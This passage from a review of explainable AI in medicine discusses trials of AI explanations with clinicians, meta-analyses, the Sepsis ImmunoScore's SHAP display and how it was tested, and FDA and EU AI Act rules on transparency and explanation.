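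Half of the participants in the dermatology study gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the others saw the AI's first. According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI's diagnosis first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract says only that this order may strengthen anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

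The preprint's figures justify the caution. Once everyone had seen the same information, the order in which they saw it made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians. Showing the AI first increased the share of deferential lay participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Among physicians with written rationales, the share rose by 19 percentage points. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, presents the effect on physicians as established, a firmer claim than the published abstract makes.

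Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), however, cite evidence in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that suggestions improve accuracy most when doctors see them before forming a hypothesis. Both effects could be real, because an early suggestion can bring to mind a disease the doctor would have missed and can also prevent the doctor from thinking of another. Which effect matters more would then depend on how often the suggestion is right.

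### The form of a written explanation

Spitzer and colleagues also tested which form of written explanation works best. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. GPT-4, which read the images and descriptions, produced both the diagnosis and the explanation. The radiologists received one of three kinds of output or worked without AI:

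- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each
- a step-by-step account that ended in a diagnosis, known as chain of thought

Radiologists given the step-by-step account were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more than those given the list, and 7.2 points more than those given a single diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

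The explanation may not have caused all of this difference, because asking GPT-4 for a different form of output also changed its diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. If every radiologist copied its answers, that one extra correct diagnosis would raise their accuracy by five percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that took account of whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. In this model, the odds of a correct answer were still about two-thirds higher with the step-by-step format than with a single diagnosis. Second, they looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy in these cases was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list,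 and the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers point out that this second check removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. Even so, the two checks gave different results, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remains uncertain.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their results support this only in comparison with a list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis did so 25 to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting errors. Those who saw the list adopted the wrong first-ranked diagnosis in 63 to 80% of cases, perhaps because a list of five seems complete and discourages doctors from considering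 other diagnoses. The cases GPT-4 got wrong also differed between formats, which may explain some of the gap.

### What the pooled evidence shows

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments with a total of 4,589 participants. The experiments covered decisions in many fields, so the results are not specific to medicine. The meta-analysis addresses inconsistent findings, as some studies reported that explanations improve decisions and others found negligible or negative effects.

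A shorter version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), examined classification tasks. People performed better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations were not the main reason. The measured effect of explanations depended on the studies' risk of bias, while the type of explanation seemed to matter little. A single result from a weakly designed study is therefore a poor basis for choosing an explanation method.

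A larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two performed better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises its results from 74 studies. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation did not account for the differences between studies.

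Ud Din and colleagues did not pool their 51 imaging studies statistically, because the studies differed too much in their designs and measures. Instead, they counted how many reported positive results. Of the studies that measured the following outcomes directly, explanations had a positive effect on:

- trust in 24 of 33
- understanding in 25 of 33
- diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34
- protection against wrong AI predictions in two of six

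The figure for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations. The review's positive examples include the 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction rather than the explanation. Counting studies also gives one with six clinicians the same weight as one with 46. Thirty-three of the 51 studies had ten or fewer evaluators, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

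Asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them. In one of the eight stronger studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. Greater trust is also an ambiguous measure of success, since it is harmful when the prediction is wrong.

According to the review, similar cases and counterfactual images are more promising than heat maps. In the strongest study it cites on these methods, 118 people were randomly assigned to see either counterfactual images or heat maps, and those who saw counterfactual images scored higher on trust, understanding and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and these outcomes do not show whether clinicians would make better diagnoses.

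Smaller studies have measured accuracy directly. In one with 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when the system showed similar cases for comparison. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate, and better at judging when to trust the system, when it presented evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single prediction. In Xu and colleagues' study, however, lay people were slightly more likely to follow wrong predictions when shown similar images than when shown heat maps, possibly because the images always supported the AI's answer. Showing evidence against the prediction may matter more than showing examples.

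### Why trials seldom test faithfulness

Most of these experiments vary whether people see an explanation, or what form it takes. Few vary how closely the explanation matches the model, so most can't show whether a more faithful explanation would help more.

Researchers can't easily sort a clinical model's explanations into faithful and unfaithful ones, so they often rely on other measures of quality. In Xu and colleagues' study, dermatologists rated how accurately an explanation described the skin image, a judgement of plausibility, and their ratings agreed only moderately. Senoner and colleagues checked that two other algorithms produced similar heat maps, but similar maps can share the same fault.

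GPT-4V's dermatology rationales could have matched the classifier's real reasons only by coincidence, because GPT-4V was given no information about the classifier except its diagnosis. The study shows how people react to persuasive medical text, but not how they would react to a rationale that described the classifier correctly.

Explanation methods are also hard to compare because their explanations usually look different. If doctors do better with a counterfactual image than with a heat map, the image could be more faithful to the model, clearer or just more novel. A fairer test would show all doctors the same prediction and use the same format for every explanation, but give half of them the true reasons and the other half false reasons that looked equally sensible.

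*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment with faulty explanations of recommended insulin doses. The explanations listed inputs and their contributions, and the researchers shuffled the contributions between the inputs, leaving the format and the recommended dose unchanged. Doctors then made decisions in ten cases without knowing that the explanations were faulty.

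However, experts had first made sure that none of the shuffled explanations matched a plausible clinical situation. The explanations were therefore medically odd as well as unfaithful to the model, and a doctor could have rejected them on medical grounds alone. An explanation that looks sensible but does not match the model is more dangerous. Researchers could ethically test such explanations only on recorded or invented cases, since they should not knowingly give false reasons to doctors who are treating real patients.

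Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant evidence so far, because its explanations exposed shortcuts that the researchers knew about. The clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. A faithful explanation can thus fail if the user doesn't notice the problem or doesn't know how to respond. But the comparison group had no explanations, so the trial didn't test whether misleading ones would have done even more harm.

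Trials also need many wrong predictions to measure such effects. Suppose a better explanation raised the rate at which doctors overrule wrong advice from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 1,560 decisions on wrong advice in each group, even if every decision were independent. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study made about 280 such decisions in each group. Including more wrong predictions would increase statistical power, but doctors might then stop trusting the AI and behave differently than they would with a model they use every day.

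## Explanations in deployed systems, clinicians' accounts and regulation

The experiments on clinicians mostly used recorded or invented cases, but some hospitals can already buy software that shows explanations for real patients. Regulatory documents describe what a company tested before selling such a product, and interviews record what clinicians think of explanations. Neither source compares patients whose doctors saw an explanation with similar patients whose doctors did not, so these sources cannot show that explanations improve care.

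### What the Sepsis ImmunoScore shows

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, estimates whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. In April 2024 it became the first AI tool for sepsis authorised by the FDA, MedTech Dive reported, although hospitals were already using others without FDA review. A doctor orders the score once, like a laboratory test, for an adult with suspected sepsis.

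According to the FDA's decision summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, the model is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that combines up to 22 inputs into a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. The screen also lists the inputs that affected the score, with red bars for those that raised it and green bars for those that lowered it. A longer bar means a larger SHAP value. Next to each input, the screen shows the patient's result and the time of the measurement.

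In the sample screen, the patient has a score of 92. Seven factors raise the score, including a respiratory rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and four lower it, including the patient's age of 56 and a white cell count of 11.5. A doctor may be surprised that this white cell count lowers the score, because 11.5 is slightly above the usual normal range and can be a sign of infection.

The baseline probably explains this. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* describes it as the average score of the 2,366 training patients, who had all had blood cultures ordered and whose average age was 64. Compared with them, a 56-year-old is fairly young, and a count of 11.5 may be unremarkable. A green bar therefore doesn't mean that a result is normal. The FDA's summary warns that the bars explain only the calculation and don't show how much weight a clinician should give a result.

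Missing results may also cause confusion. The sample screen lists albumin, a blood protein, as unavailable, but the software estimates a value from the patient's other results and uses that estimate in the score.

The bars also don't measure probability, because the score is not a probability. In the validation data, 41% of patients with scores between about 50 and 67 had sepsis, compared with 42% of those with scores between about 67 and 87. Each band contained only about 100 patients, so the true difference may be larger. Even so, red bars that raise a patient's score from 60 to 80 may correspond to little or no increase in the risk of sepsis.

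### How Prenosis tested the bars

The software estimates each SHAP value from 100 rounds of random sampling. If an input's contribution had a standard deviation of 10 points between rounds, the average of 100 rounds would typically be off by about one point. The software uses a fixed seed, so it draws the same random numbers every time. Rerunning the calculation for the same patient therefore gives the same bars with the same sampling error, and doesn't show that they are accurate.

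Prenosis tested how much the bars change when the measurements are slightly wrong. It made 200 copies of each validation patient's data and added random errors of a realistic size, such as up to 10% for creatinine. It then calculated the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the bars differ much more between patients than between copies of the same patient. The target was above 0.90 for the ten most important inputs and above 0.75 for the others, with none below 0.50. Every input met its target except temperature, which was between 0.50 and 0.75. According to the summary, this was because the test allowed large errors for temperature.

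The summary concludes that the SHAP values are "adequately reproducible and correct". The test shows only that they are reproducible, and reproducible values can still be wrong.

Prenosis also tested whether the score tolerates missing data. It replaced all ten optional inputs with estimates for 305 patients, and 83 of them moved to a different risk category. The company could have adapted this into a removal test of the explanation by replacing the inputs with each patient's longest bars, then separately those with the shortest, and comparing the effects on the score.

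There is some reason to trust the bars without such a test. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) describes them as interventional SHAP values, the version that uses independent filling. An input the model ignores should therefore get no bar, though impossible combinations of measurements can still distort the bars for other inputs.

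### How Prenosis tested the users

In a test for the FDA, 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians answered questions about a picture of the screen during a video call, at least a day after a training session. They had to find results, interpret the risk category and show that they understood the bars. They also said whether they found the bars useful. All of them scored above the 90% pass mark.

Watson and colleagues, who include developers of the software, report similar results from 30 clinicians who saw the screen with and without the bars. The clinicians interpreted the bars correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and in all 240 they said the bars helped them understand how the software had produced its result. All 30 preferred the screen with the bars.

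This is good evidence that trained clinicians can read the display. However, the study's main outcomes were correct reading and self-reported understanding, so it doesn't show whether the bars changed anyone's judgement about a patient or whether clinicians could use them to recognise a wrong score. Wrong scores do occur. In the validation study, seven of the 232 patients in the low-risk category had sepsis.

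When the FDA (2024) authorised the software, it listed over-reliance and misinterpretation among the risks. Its measures to reduce these risks were user testing, labelling and on-screen information to help interpret the output. Prenosis must also monitor the software after sale. It plans to compare the risk categories with patients' outcomes and look for changes in the incoming data, but the FDA's summary mentions no checks on the bars.

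### What clinicians say they want

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make treatment decisions on real sepsis cases with advice from an AI system. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but they did not necessarily follow its advice. Some ignored it and some trusted it. Clinicians also often followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a doctor might give the recommended fluids but wait before starting a drug to raise blood pressure.

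Negotiation makes explanations harder to evaluate, because a record of whether the doctor "accepted" the advice would not capture it. It also suggests that a single explanation for a whole treatment plan is too coarse, since a doctor who doubts only the drug needs to know why the system recommended it. But the clinicians were taking part in a study, and they may treat such advice differently on a busy ward.

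Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. What clinicians needed to know also depended on their role and the situation. A list of SHAP values may therefore interest developers more than clinicians.

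The clinicians also described trying systems out in practice to learn how they behave. This resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to run the model repeatedly, but it is less systematic, because a clinician sees only the patients who come in and may never learn whether some predictions were right. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and responsibility to their institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty. An explanation that raises doubts about a score is of limited use if nobody has decided what the clinician should do next.

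Interviews like these are useful for finding needs that developers overlooked, but eight clinicians from one country can't show how common those needs are. People may also use software differently from how they describe using it. The interviews are two years old, and clinicians have since had much more contact with AI.

### Wanting an explanation and deciding better with one

Patients and doctors may want different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what produces an outcome and how. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

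These preferences are hard to satisfy honestly. SHAP and LIME can't identify what caused a patient's illness. A patient given the counterfactual "Your score would have been low if your blood pressure had been normal" could easily take it as a promise that treatment will remove the danger.

Clinicians' preferences matter if they refuse to use an accurate score that comes without reasons. Watson and colleagues suggest that transparency may increase adoption. But wider use helps only if the score improves on what clinicians would have done without it, and attractive explanations could also increase the use of a bad score. In the trials, explanations raised trust and satisfaction more reliably than they protected people from wrong predictions.

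A hospital could measure the difference directly. It could show the ImmunoScore with bars on some randomly chosen wards and without them on others, then compare how quickly septic patients receive antibiotics and how many other patients receive antibiotics they don't need.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation in the United States

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

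1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, diagnoses or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

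The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It is not legally binding, and companies may meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

Explanations can't exempt many of the best-known clinical AI systems from FDA device regulation. A chest X-ray reader fails the first criterion however good its heat maps are. A sepsis alarm fails the fourth even if it lists the reasons for an alert, because the FDA considers it unlikely that a professional has time to review them in an emergency. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 guidance removed most of the language under which urgent uses automatically failed the third criterion, but added language on urgency to the fourth.

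For less urgent software that uses only medical records, the FDA recommends that the company provide:

- the purpose of the software and the patients and professionals it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant
- a plain-language account of the method, the development data and the validation results
- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

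A SHAP plot could contribute to the last item, and the guidance says that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion for three reasons. It doesn't adequately disclose which medical information it uses, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and doesn't show the key variables behind its recommendations. An attribution would address only the third problem, and part of the first if it listed every input.

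It is also doubtful that an attribution would count as the "basis" of a recommendation. In two of the FDA's three examples that pass, the professional can check the recommendation against something outside the software. In one, the software recommends options for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches a published guideline, so the doctor can read the guideline and disagree. With a SHAP plot, the doctor can confirm that the patient's creatinine is 0.85 but can't confirm that this value lowered the score by the amount shown.

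The third example comes closer to a statistical explanation. Software for patients with chronic lung disease shows how a patient's daily steps compare with those of similar people, describes its analysis in plain language and lists any days with missing data. In a case this simple, an attribution plot together with the other information might be enough for a doctor to review the recommendation independently. That would be much harder to argue for software with dozens of interacting inputs.

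Software that fails a criterion is not illegal. The FDA regulates it as a device, as it does the ImmunoScore.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act instead sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The current text of its main transparency rule, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers (usually the companies that develop the systems) to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals that use the software, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

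Article 13 doesn't explicitly require an explanation of each prediction. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A company could therefore argue that a clear guide to the score, its accuracy and its limits is enough. The AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques as one way to help comply with the article. A SHAP plot could help, but it would not make up for missing information about where the model performs badly.

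Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because they fall under the product-safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. The law firm Taylor Wessing says a political agreement in May 2026 settled this question. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), devices in classes IIa, IIb and III can be high-risk, but most in the lowest class are not. Devices that hospitals make for their own use are also not high-risk, so a hospital that builds its own sepsis model may not have to meet Article 13.

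These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the article will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which include medical devices. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to those under Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and education.

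### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the systems in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. They can do so if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

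A patient whose X-ray software missed a tumour would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because such software is high-risk through Annex I. Emergency triage is an exception, because Annex III includes systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first. The trade site MedDeviceGuide also places triage algorithms under Annex III if they are not certified as medical devices. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that some medical devices may fall under Annex III too. Certification alone may not, then, remove the right to an explanation.

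Data protection law sometimes gives patients a separate right to an explanation, mainly for significant decisions made without human involvement. AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 matters only where that right doesn't apply. In hospitals a clinician usually makes the final decision, so Article 86 is more relevant to triage. Its starting date is less clear than Article 13's. The date for Annex III systems has been postponed to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties on providers, so the postponement may not cover it.

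A feature attribution alone would not satisfy Article 86, because the article concerns the hospital's decision as well as the software's output. Suppose triage software rates a patient as non-urgent, a nurse agrees, and the patient gets worse while waiting. The hospital would have to explain what the software recommended, how much weight the nurse gave it and what else the nurse considered. SHAP values could help explain the software's recommendation, but not how the nurse reached a decision.

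### Whether regulators ask for evidence of faithfulness

None of these rules explicitly requires evidence that an explanation is faithful. The FDA's order for the ImmunoScore, which also sets the conditions for similar sepsis devices, requires tests of the score's accuracy, its response to measurement errors and missing data, and whether users can interpret the results. The guidance on decision support mentions usability testing, which can show that doctors understand an explanation but not that it matches the model.

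Both texts arguably imply that explanations must be faithful. A doctor who reads a false account of how the software reached its recommendation has not reviewed the basis for it. Article 13 requires instructions to be "correct", so a company that described its heat maps as showing the reasons for a diagnosis might have to defend that description. But neither text defines a test for faithfulness, and a company could avoid the problem by making a weaker claim, for example that the map highlights "areas of interest".

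Regulators would struggle to set a single pass mark for faithfulness, because each available check can fail a good explanation or pass a bad one. They could more easily require companies to state exactly what an explanation measures and report one relevant test. For a SHAP display, the company would disclose the baseline, how the software fills in missing inputs and the likely sampling error. It would also report how far the score moves when typical values replace the inputs with the longest bars. The ImmunoScore's public documents already give the baseline and the number of sampling rounds.
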